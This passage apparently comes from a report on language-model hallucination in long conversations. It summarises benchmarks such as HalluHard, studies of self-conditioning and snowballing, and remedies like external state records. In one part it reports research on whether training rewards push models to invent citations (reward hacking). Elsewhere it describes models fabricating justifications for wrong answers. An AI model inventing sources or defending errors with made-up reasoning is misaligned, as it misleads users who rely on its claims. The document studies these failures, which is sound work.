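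Both sides expect models to invent facts where training data are thin. They disagree about whether a model can tell when it doesn't know something, and here the evidence favours Kalai and colleagues. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models estimated reasonably well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right. GPT-5-mini also made fewer errors on SimpleQA by declining to answer some questions. The negative scores at higher penalties suggest that models can judge what they don't know only roughly, so an external check is still valuable. But the oracle needs a store of verified facts, and nobody has compiled one yet for a new evidence memo.

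The same work on the hallucination scale summarises a mathematical argument by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer with a deliberately trivial counterexample: a program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is of little use. The practical problem is to abstain at the right moments while remaining useful.

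If rewards encourage guessing, training that rewards convincing answers should make models invent more. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and an invented citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this by putting 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve open models, saved at successive stages of training. Among models trained beyond pretraining, an estimated 34% of replies to a plain question contained a citation that was invented or didn't support the claim. The figure rose to 74% when the question asked for at least two citations. It was 28 points lower when the question asked for a longer answer instead and didn't mention sources, so length explains only part of the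 increase.

Models fresh from pretraining invented few citations, but they rarely cited anything. Naboulsi had predicted that later training would increase invented citations most for real but obscure sources, where the incentive to guess is strongest, but this did not happen. The models may simply have been following an instruction to supply two citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause fake citations is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right because the study never varied the rewards. It also tested none of the leading commercial models.

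Asking a model for sources makes its answer easier to check, but can also lead it to invent them. When Naboulsi told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of replies with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

### How HalluHard works

The most detailed measurements of invented claims in conversation come from HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming. The legal questions come mainly from an earlier study of legal research tools, with some modelled on bar exams. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions draw on published guidelines, and the programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. Experts in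 each field reviewed the questions.

Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two replies, another language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. In the three fields other than programming, the answering model must support its factual claims with inline citations.

Fan and colleagues first use a language model to extract each reply's atomic claims that come with a citation. They sample five claims per reply in 100 conversations per field, giving at most 1,500 claims for each model and field. A judge based on GPT-5-mini then searches the web in up to five rounds. It opens web pages and PDFs because search snippets often omit the passage needed to check a claim. It counts a claim as a hallucination if it finds a reference failure or a content failure.

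Programming needs a different method because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same reply. The judge therefore checks the whole reply for installation commands, imports or function calls that refer to things that don't exist, and counts the reply as hallucinated if it finds any.

### Results by model and field

These are the hallucination rates for a selection of the models, in per cent:

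| Model | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
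| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 88.6 | 88.1 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 93.5 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |

Larger and newer models did better within each family, but without search, every model failed on more than 70% of its claims in research and medicine. Failure rates were much lower in law, perhaps because many legal commentaries and court opinions repeat the rules that bar exams test.

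The programming figure in the last column is a share of whole replies, while the other figures are shares of claims. Across only the three fields with citations, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average from 71.5% to 30.6%.

### What web search fixes

Search nearly eliminated invented sources. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, while failures of content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The content figures overlap with the reference figures, because a claim with a nonexistent source also fails the content test. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims with a real source that doesn't support them:

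| Research questions, % of claims | Source missing or misidentified | Real source, claim unsupported | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| The same with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| The same with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

For GPT-5.2, the middle column barely changed. Search helped somewhat with content, because more claims now had a real source. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude. About three-quarters of the remaining hallucinations in Claude's answers still cited a real source. If the analyst only confirms that each cited trial exists, most of these errors will stay in the memo.

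Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then have only a paper's title and abstract, and its account of the details may be a guess. Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, whereas GPT more often retrieved research papers, and the researchers suggest that this explains Claude's advantage on content. If so, part of the advantage comes from citing easier sources, and an evidence memo would need the research papers.

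Search brought no visible benefit in two cases. GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

### Later turns and longer reasoning

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, in which a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, and they point to wrong citations that reappear in later replies. Rates fell in programming, where conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to one function or one slow query, which left less room for invented code.

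The rise in the other three fields may be partly due to harder questions, as with the patients' follow-up questions on Reddit. In law, the simulated user is told to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, and these may well need more obscure sources than general questions do.

More reasoning before the answer helped some models. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one. Longer reasoning also made answers longer, which left more to check. GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources at high effort, compared with 647 without reasoning. The researchers also tried lowering the temperature in two models, and it made almost no difference.

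### Obscure items and fictitious ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. Some questions were about obscure facts, such as the dimensions of a real painting in a local gallery or who wrote a real paper with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording about paintings and papers that didn't exist. Models were more likely to decline to answer questions about the fictitious items and more likely to invent answers about the real ones.

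The researchers suggest that the training text contains nothing about a fictitious title but a little about an obscure one. With an obscure title, the model therefore has some chance of guessing right, and the grading that Kalai and colleagues describe makes the guess worthwhile. Naboulsi's failed prediction is evidence against the second half of this explanation, although that experiment used smaller models and asked about citations rather than short facts.

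This result limits what analysts can learn from a common test, which is to ask a model about a made-up trial and see whether it declines to answer. A model that declines might still invent the enrolment of a small real trial. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern.

### What the rates do and don't measure

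Fan and colleagues chose their questions to be hard, so a 30% rate does not mean that 30% of everything a model writes is false. The judge is also strict. It rejected one reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645, and it counts a claim as unsupported if the source backs only part of it. The rate counts all these failures equally, although some, such as a reversed trial result, would matter anywhere, while others would matter in a court filing but hardly at all in a briefing.

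The instruction to cite sources may also raise the rate, given what Naboulsi found. The benchmark shows that hallucination can increase between the first reply and the third, but three turns are a short conversation, and extending that trend to the sixtieth reply would be guesswork.

### Rates in 2026

The results in the HalluHard paper end with models from December 2025. More recent figures come from other tests, which measure different things.

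Developers report much lower rates on ordinary prompts. AIGazine, a news site, says that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and, with reasoning on, found that 0.8% of its claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives 10.9% for the same model and a lower figure with web browsing, so the 5.8% probably comes from tests with browsing. On HalluHard, the same model with search had a hallucination rate of 38.2%. The difference reflects the questions and the strictness of the judge. Work on obscure trials and precise citations is closer to HalluHard than to ordinary prompts.

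AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. The website Live in the Future lists spring 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The site's figure of 1.51 wrong answers for every right one from GPT-5.5 is a miscalculation. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, and the 86% applies only to the other 43%, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 for every right answer.

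Knowing more facts does not make a model better at abstaining. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came first for factual recall on this test but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A later article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5. Rankings also depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 does well at abstaining, but CodingFleet, a software vendor, reports that it had a poor hallucination rate, 12.0%, when summarizing a supplied document. On the hardest items in *HalluWorld* (2026), which scores answers against an explicit model of what is true, the hallucination rate was 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's much older o3 did slightly better, at 15.5%.

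Developers' statements are hard to compare with these tests. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI uses an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra. Two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) say the model's technical report does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

Taken together, the figures put the present rate at around 1% of claims for everyday questions and around 30% or more for demanding questions with citations, even with search. The gap matters most when a reply contains many claims. If each claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a reply with 20 claims contains none is

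0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008,

or 0.08%, about one reply in 1,250. At an error rate of 0.8%, the same calculation gives 85%.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since one misread trial can make several claims wrong. If errors cluster in a few replies, more replies will have none. In the most extreme case, every claim would be wrong in 30% of replies and no claim would be wrong in the other 70%. The average would still be six wrong claims for every 20.

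## Building on its own earlier mistakes

Reply 9 of the invented memo gives the trial's enrolment as 4,100 participants instead of 1,400, and this error can spread to later replies. At turn 20 the analyst asks for deaths per thousand participants, and the model divides by 4,100. At turn 30 it calls the trial the largest of its kind, because no other trial in the transcript has so many participants. Each reply is consistent with the earlier ones and adds more text that depends on the wrong number.

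This is self-conditioning, in which a model bases later replies on its own earlier ones, right or wrong. Pretraining favours likely continuations, and a figure of 4,100 that has appeared in a text will probably appear again. The model can reuse one wrong fact, as it does with the enrolment. Mistakes in the transcript can also make new, unrelated mistakes more likely. Researchers have found both effects.

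### Defending a wrong answer

The early evidence came from single replies. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before working through the problem, and GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time. The models then made up reasons for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677, a prime number, was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

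The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new chat, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so a gap in the model's knowledge cannot explain most of these errors. Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model makes a false claim that fits its earlier mistake, although it would reject the claim if asked separately. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct answer to each of these questions was "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would have done well on them.

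Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

### Planting mistakes in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task to study the effect over many turns. The model has a list that pairs words with numbers. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

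Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so each error counted only once. The share of correct turns still fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

This could have happened because the input was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat below its starting level even when every earlier total was right, so length alone had an effect. It fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, even though the length stayed the same. The researchers suggest that this is related to a useful ability, learning a task from examples in the input, because a history full of wrong answers gives the model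 bad examples.

It is even easier to make a model reuse a single wrong value. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B processed a ledger and numbered each record. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put a note with the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Serval did not test whether one correction would have been enough.

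### Larger models and reasoning models

Making models larger helped them stay accurate over more turns, but it did not help with self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes when the history already contains some. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped when Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into it.

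Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in this task. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, which may be why the mistakes did no harm. Telling models to recheck the previous total worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors while checking.

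Reasoning models don't avoid the problem as completely in other tasks. The performance of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped as much as that of other models in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on videos, asking which object or moment a set of clues described. On average, the models scored 22% lower when they received the clues over several turns instead of in one list. The drop was only 6% for o3 and 8% for Grok 4.3, compared with 42% for the worst model. Reasoning seems to reduce the problem, but these models also differ from the others in many other ways.

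Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading records of AI agents' failed attempts at three tests, which involved shopping on a website, household tasks in a text-based world and questions that required research. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept rewording a search that had already failed. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such a record are wrong is partly subjective.

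### When earlier replies outweigh the evidence

The analyst's trial reports stay in the transcript, so the model could in principle notice that 4,100 is wrong. The video experiment tested a similar situation, because the video remained in the input throughout. Suresh and colleagues edited the models' earlier replies and had them answer the final question again. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models:

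| Earlier replies in the transcript | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| None | 50.8 | 53.8 |
| The same wrong answer each time | 15.7 | 46.0 |
| The right answer each time | 92.7 | 59.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B mostly repeated whatever answer the researchers had planted, even though it could have checked the video. GPT-4.1 was much less affected.

The researchers then greyed out the video frames that contained the evidence and, for comparison, the same number of other frames. Greying out the evidence lowered scores by 15.0 points more than greying out other frames when the clues came in a single message, but by only 5.7 points more in a conversation that included the model's replies. When the researchers deleted the replies, the difference rose to 13.7 points. The models relied less on the video when their own earlier answers were available.

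A reminder to look at the evidence may help. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 4,992 six-turn conversations about images and introduced a false premise at the third turn. Accuracy collapsed over the next few turns, then recovered considerably at the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. The analyst could ask the model to take the enrolment figure from the trial report and quote the passage. None of these studies tested this with long documents, and the false premise in *MM-Snowball* was planted rather than the model's own mistake.

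### Removing the replies from real chats

If old replies can do this much harm, it may be better not to send them back to the model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested this on 350 real chats of five to ten turns each. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared each reply based on a reduced history with the one based on the full history, and chose the better one for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions on quality and agreed with 74.

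The table shows how many of the four models did about as well as with the full history, or better:

| What the model received besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The summaries and the single previous exchange were only about an eighth as long as the full history. They were enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that needed no history, such as a general question about Python in the middle of a chat.

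The replies in these histories came from the original chats, so other models had written them. The researchers also ran a version in which each model received its own replies. Leaving the replies out worked better in that version, and two of the four models did better without them.

An old reply can damage a new one. In one chat, the user had asked for code that used UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". Both are methods for drawing complicated data as a simple map. When the earlier code was in its input, the model copied the UMAP code's setting for measuring distances, the Jaccard metric, into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier code, the model wrote a correct program.

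The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It found that something from an earlier reply had wrongly carried over into 104 of them (14.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 had kept to the content or form of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something different. When the researchers replaced the old replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers, all 96 problems disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but some of the result was guaranteed, because a model cannot repeat a false claim from a reply that has been removed.

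### The same messages with and without replies

A judge's preferences are a soft measure. Şenol used maths problems with known answers in the first of two studies, taking 48 sharded problems from Laban and colleagues' collection. Each model received the same user messages twice, once with its own earlier replies and once without them. These are the shares of problems it solved by the last turn:

| Model | With its replies | Without its replies |
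|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 |

The difference for Llama could be due to chance. Across all three models, a model solved a problem only without its replies in 34 cases and only with them in 5. With 48 problems, the size of the effect is uncertain. For GPT-4o-mini, the plausible range is 6 to 35 percentage points.

The models could end each reply with either an answer or a statement that they needed more information. When its earlier replies were in the transcript, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for information at the last turn, even though it already had all it needed. It was repeating behaviour that had been correct earlier, so self-conditioning can cause errors even when the earlier replies contain no false statements.

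Deleting the replies also shortened the input, so Şenol attributes the result to keeping the replies as a whole, not specifically to their content. Li and colleagues ran a control in which they repeated "Acknowledged" to the length of the old replies. This made almost no difference, which suggests that length matters little at this scale.

The study also included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and the results were much more mixed. Blanking out every earlier reply raised scores by an average of 0.027, with large changes in both directions. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Because successes were more common to begin with, the net gain was only 108 correct answers in 1,924 conversations. Scores for calling software tools rose by 0.223, while scores for writing Python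 functions fell by 0.133. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149 without its earlier replies.

### Which replies to keep

Many messages make no sense without the reply they refer to. In one of the real chats, the user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working." About a third of the later messages in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* referred to an earlier reply in this way without giving concrete feedback. When GPT-5.2 answered follow-up messages in general without seeing the earlier replies, its answers won only about 30% of the comparisons. Similarly, the model couldn't shorten the memo's third paragraph for the analyst if someone had deleted that paragraph from the conversation.

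A model can also benefit from good work in its earlier replies. GPT-5 did worse on patients' follow-up questions when physicians' answers replaced its own earlier ones, and Munnangi and Savage take this as a sign that the model's answers had been helping it.

Deleting only the harmful replies would be a compromise, but they are hard to identify. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with a single message, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement raised the score in 63.7% of them. Some of these successes may be luck, since each conversation had about six replies to try and a rerun can succeed by chance. In a smaller test that compared the edits with plain reruns, 57 of 219 edits helped, 35 did harm and 127 made no difference. A reply's recency barely predicted whether removing it would help. The researchers also needed the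 correct answer to tell which edits had worked, and a user wouldn't have it.

The team that studied real chats trained a program to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its old replies. With this program, GPT-5.2 kept more than 99% of the performance it had with the full history, while using 87% of the tokens. The answers did not get better, and the program was weak at predicting when the old replies would help.

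There is better evidence for using short summaries of earlier replies. They record what the model has already done but leave out most of the text it might copy. In one chat, a user asked for a new function to split up Hebrew text. The model wrote it when given summaries, but when given the full history it only reworked code from its first reply. However, a summary of reply 9 could still include the mistaken figure of 4,100 trial participants while leaving out the surrounding text that might reveal the mistake.

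For the memo, the analyst could keep the existing chat for revising paragraphs and start a new one for each separate question, pasting in figures already checked against the reports. This suggestion follows from the experiments, though none of them tested it in practice.

### Do errors cluster in some chats?

Self-conditioning also affects how errors are spread across chats. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of making an error at each turn, whatever happened before. The chance that a chat of 50 turns contains no errors is

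0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. Sinha and colleagues turn this calculation around to find how long a chat can be before its chance of staying free of errors falls to s. If p is the chance of getting a turn right, the length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.98 and s = 0.5, H is about 34 turns.

Now suppose that the first error raises the chance of an error at every later turn to 10%. The table compares the two assumptions for chats of 50 turns. In the middle row, the starting rate is lower, so that the average number of errors is the same as with a constant 2%:

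| Chance of an error at each turn | Chats with no errors | Errors per chat | Errors per chat that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 36% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.65%, then 10% after the first error | 72% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 2%, then 10% after the first error | 36% | 2.5 | 3.9 |

If errors lead to more errors, an average of one per chat can mean that most chats are clean and the rest have several errors each. The share of clean chats alone isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. If the error rate before the first mistake is 2%, the share of clean chats is 36% whether or not that mistake leads to others.

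In the available data, errors tend to cluster. In Munnangi and Savage's medical conversations, all five models gave completely wrong answers more often after another completely wrong answer (35 to 44% of the time) than after a fully correct one (6 to 22%). The carry-over problems in GPT-5.2's replies were also concentrated in fewer chats than independent errors would be. At least one appeared in 39% of the 150 chats, compared with about 53% expected if each of the 729 replies had an independent 14.3% chance of a problem. HalluHard's repeated citations are another example, since one invented source can cause errors in several replies.

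Clustering alone doesn't prove self-conditioning, since some patients' cases may be harder throughout. Error rates can also rise during a task without any earlier mistake of the same kind. In Serval's ledger, the model had to recognise records it had seen before. Among runs with no earlier error of this kind, its error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to about 1.1% afterwards. The later steps included repeats of much older records, and the model also began to mistake new records for old ones.

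The experiments with planted mistakes show that an error in the transcript can cause others. But they used artificial tasks, and nobody has measured how much of the clustering in real chats of 50 turns or more comes from self-conditioning. Whatever the cause, someone checking the memo has good reason to expect errors to cluster. After finding the wrong enrolment in reply 9, the analyst should recheck everything the model later wrote about that trial, including calculations that look correct.

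## Losing track of what is still in the transcript

The wrong enrolment figure in the invented memo does harm because the model keeps using it. Replies can also fail to reflect correct text that is still in the transcript, as happened with the analyst's rule about trial protocols and could happen with the new price list from turn 35.

### Why text in the input can go unused

Transformers use a calculation called attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Each earlier token gets a score s for how well it matches what the model needs at that point. The scores then become weights, through the same kind of formula that turns scores into probabilities during sampling:

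weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)).

The weights always add up to 1, so more tokens share the same total in a longer input. Suppose one token scores 10 and the others score 0. That token gets 69% of the weight in an input of 10,000 tokens, but only 10% in an input of 200,000.

Similar items reduce a token's weight much more than unrelated text does. If eight tokens in the shorter input score 10, each gets 12% of the weight, so seven similar tokens reduce the eighth's weight nearly as much as 190,000 tokens of filler would. Real models run many of these calculations in parallel and in successive layers, and training can sharpen the scores, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

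A fact that the user has since replaced also competes with the current one. The old price of the screening test matches a question about the price as well as the new price does, and only the later message shows which is current. Dokme and Heck's measurements are consistent with this, since a replaced value kept a little under half of its influence on the output.

### Position and length

The best-known early finding comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was near the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle.

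Position mattered less in *Context Rot* (2025), a later study by Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications. The study covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma hid a sentence at 11 positions in a long text and found that results varied clearly with the length of the text but not notably with the sentence's position.

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers kept the question and the hidden answer the same and changed only the amount of text around them. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" They wrote eight possible answers, some worded more like the question than others. In short texts, the better models found even the answers worded less like the question. In longer texts, they missed more answers, and scores fell fastest for those with less similar wording.

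The researchers also added near misses, such as advice from a college professor or a high school classmate. One near miss lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

The trial reports among the memo's documents all concern the same screening test, and each trial has its own enrolment, follow-up period and number of deaths. For a question about one trial's enrolment, the figures from all the other trials are distractors.

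Chroma has a commercial interest in this result, because its search software lets an application send a model a few relevant passages instead of a long text. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests. The models it tested were among the best of mid-2025 and are now well out of date, so the size of the decline may have changed a good deal.

### Why one planted sentence is too easy

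The usual test of how well models handle long inputs is called "needle in a haystack". The tester puts one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to find it. Models have scored almost perfectly on this test for some time, which has encouraged people to believe that long inputs are no longer a problem.

Such a score proves little about work like the memo. The question usually shares words with the planted sentence, so the model only has to match them, and nothing else in the text resembles the answer. The sentence may also stand out because of its topic. When Chroma hid sentences in a collection of essays, models found the ones about search technology more easily than the ones about writing, which blended in. When it used research papers instead of essays, the topic made little difference.

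Harder tests remove these advantages. In NoLiMa, for example, the model must identify which character has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so it has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. AbsenceBench tests whether a model notices that a passage is missing, which is closer to spotting that the memo leaves out the largest trial. According to Chroma, performance on both tests declines as the text gets longer.

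In the multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) test, the user makes almost the same request several times during a long conversation, and the model later has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the fifth of eight. All eight replies match the question's wording equally well, so the model has to keep track of their order. Picking one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The analyst would need the model to have this ability if she asked for eight versions of the memo's conclusion and later wanted the third one back.

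Mai and Attia (2025) included OpenAI's version of this test in *HELM Long Context*, a public ranking of models, along with four other tests that use inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. They wrote that recent models still had room to improve on many of these tests. A user can learn more from a model's score on the eight-item version, at the length the chat will reach, than from the size of its context window. But a model could score well and still make mistakes with the memo's prices, because none of the eight replies in the test replaces an earlier one.

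### A hundred turns of changing facts

Şenol's second study directly tested how well models track changing facts. Each dialogue has 100 turns and is about a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the volumes in laboratory containers or a chain of project deadlines. At every turn the user reports one or more events, such as a delivery, a transfer or a correction, sometimes with irrelevant sentences mixed in. The user then asks one question, for instance about a total, a difference or the largest value. A separate program calculates the exact answer.

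Şenol set the difficulty of the questions on a 12-level scale. Each step up the scale makes the questions harder in one way, such as by adding events to a message or quantities to the question. Before the main experiment, Şenol tried single questions on each model to find which levels were easy, medium and hard for it. In the main experiment, some dialogues stayed easy or hard throughout, and others changed level at set turns.

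Three models each worked through 30 dialogues twice. In one version, they received the full transcript. In the other, they received only the new message and a record of the current state, which the program had computed. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Record, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
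| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The collapse also happened in dialogues that stayed easy, so harder questions can't explain it. After turn 20, accuracy in these dialogues was 0.10 to 0.14 with the transcript and 0.82 to 0.86 with the record. In dialogues that went from easy to hard and back to easy, accuracy with the record recovered when the questions became easier, but accuracy with the transcript never did. None of the automatic signals that Şenol tried reliably warned of the collapse.

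### Following one warehouse

In Şenol's example, the user reports at turn 7 that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and asks at turn 8 how many it now holds. If it held 25 before the delivery, the right answer is 65. But a model that has the transcript, and that wrongly gave the stock as 35 at turn 5, may add 40 to that and answer 75.

With the record, the input at turn t is

C_t = (s_{t−1}, u_t),

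where s_{t−1} is the correct state after the previous turn and u_t is the new message. At turn 8 the model therefore sees a line giving 65 crates for warehouse B, followed by the question. If the user then says at turn 9 that the delivery was really 30 crates, the record shows 55 from turn 10 onwards and the number 65 is gone. The transcript still contains the delivery of 40, the correction to 30 and the model's answer of 65.

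The record shortens the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, removes the model's earlier replies, and supplies a correct starting point. Because these changes happen together, Şenol treats the comparison as a test of a remedy, not an explanation of the collapse. The study did not include a third version with only the user's messages, which would have shown how much of the harm came from the model's own replies.

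The correct starting point matters because it also reduces the work. With the record, the model has to handle only the latest events. With the transcript, it has to apply every relevant event since the start, or rely on its own earlier answers. Şenol's scale fixes the difficulty of each new message and question, but it doesn't fix the number of past events behind an answer. Suppose that an answer at turn 20 depends on 20 updates, and that the model applies each one correctly 89% of the time. Its chance of a correct answer is then

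0.89^20 ≈ 0.10,

which is about what the study found after turn 20. A model could therefore do this badly without overlooking a single message. In the actual dialogues, the number of updates behind an answer varies, so this calculation shows only that accumulated slips could be enough.

The three models are also small or old, partly by choice, because the method needs models that get some single questions wrong. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, did too well on such questions even after Şenol added harder levels. That is a good sign for newer models, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be after 60 turns of changes.

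### Keeping a record outside the chat

Şenol recommends keeping the current state in a verified store outside the transcript and sending it with each request, wherever the state can be written down explicitly. Serval's ledger experiment supports the same idea on a smaller scale, because a note with the correct count brought the model back to the right number. For the memo, the record might look like this at turn 45:

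| Item | Current entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who the programme covers | People over 60 | Analyst's message, turn 12 |
| Price of each test | Price on the new list | Price list, turn 35 |
| Trials to leave out | Any without a published protocol | Analyst's message, turn 2 |
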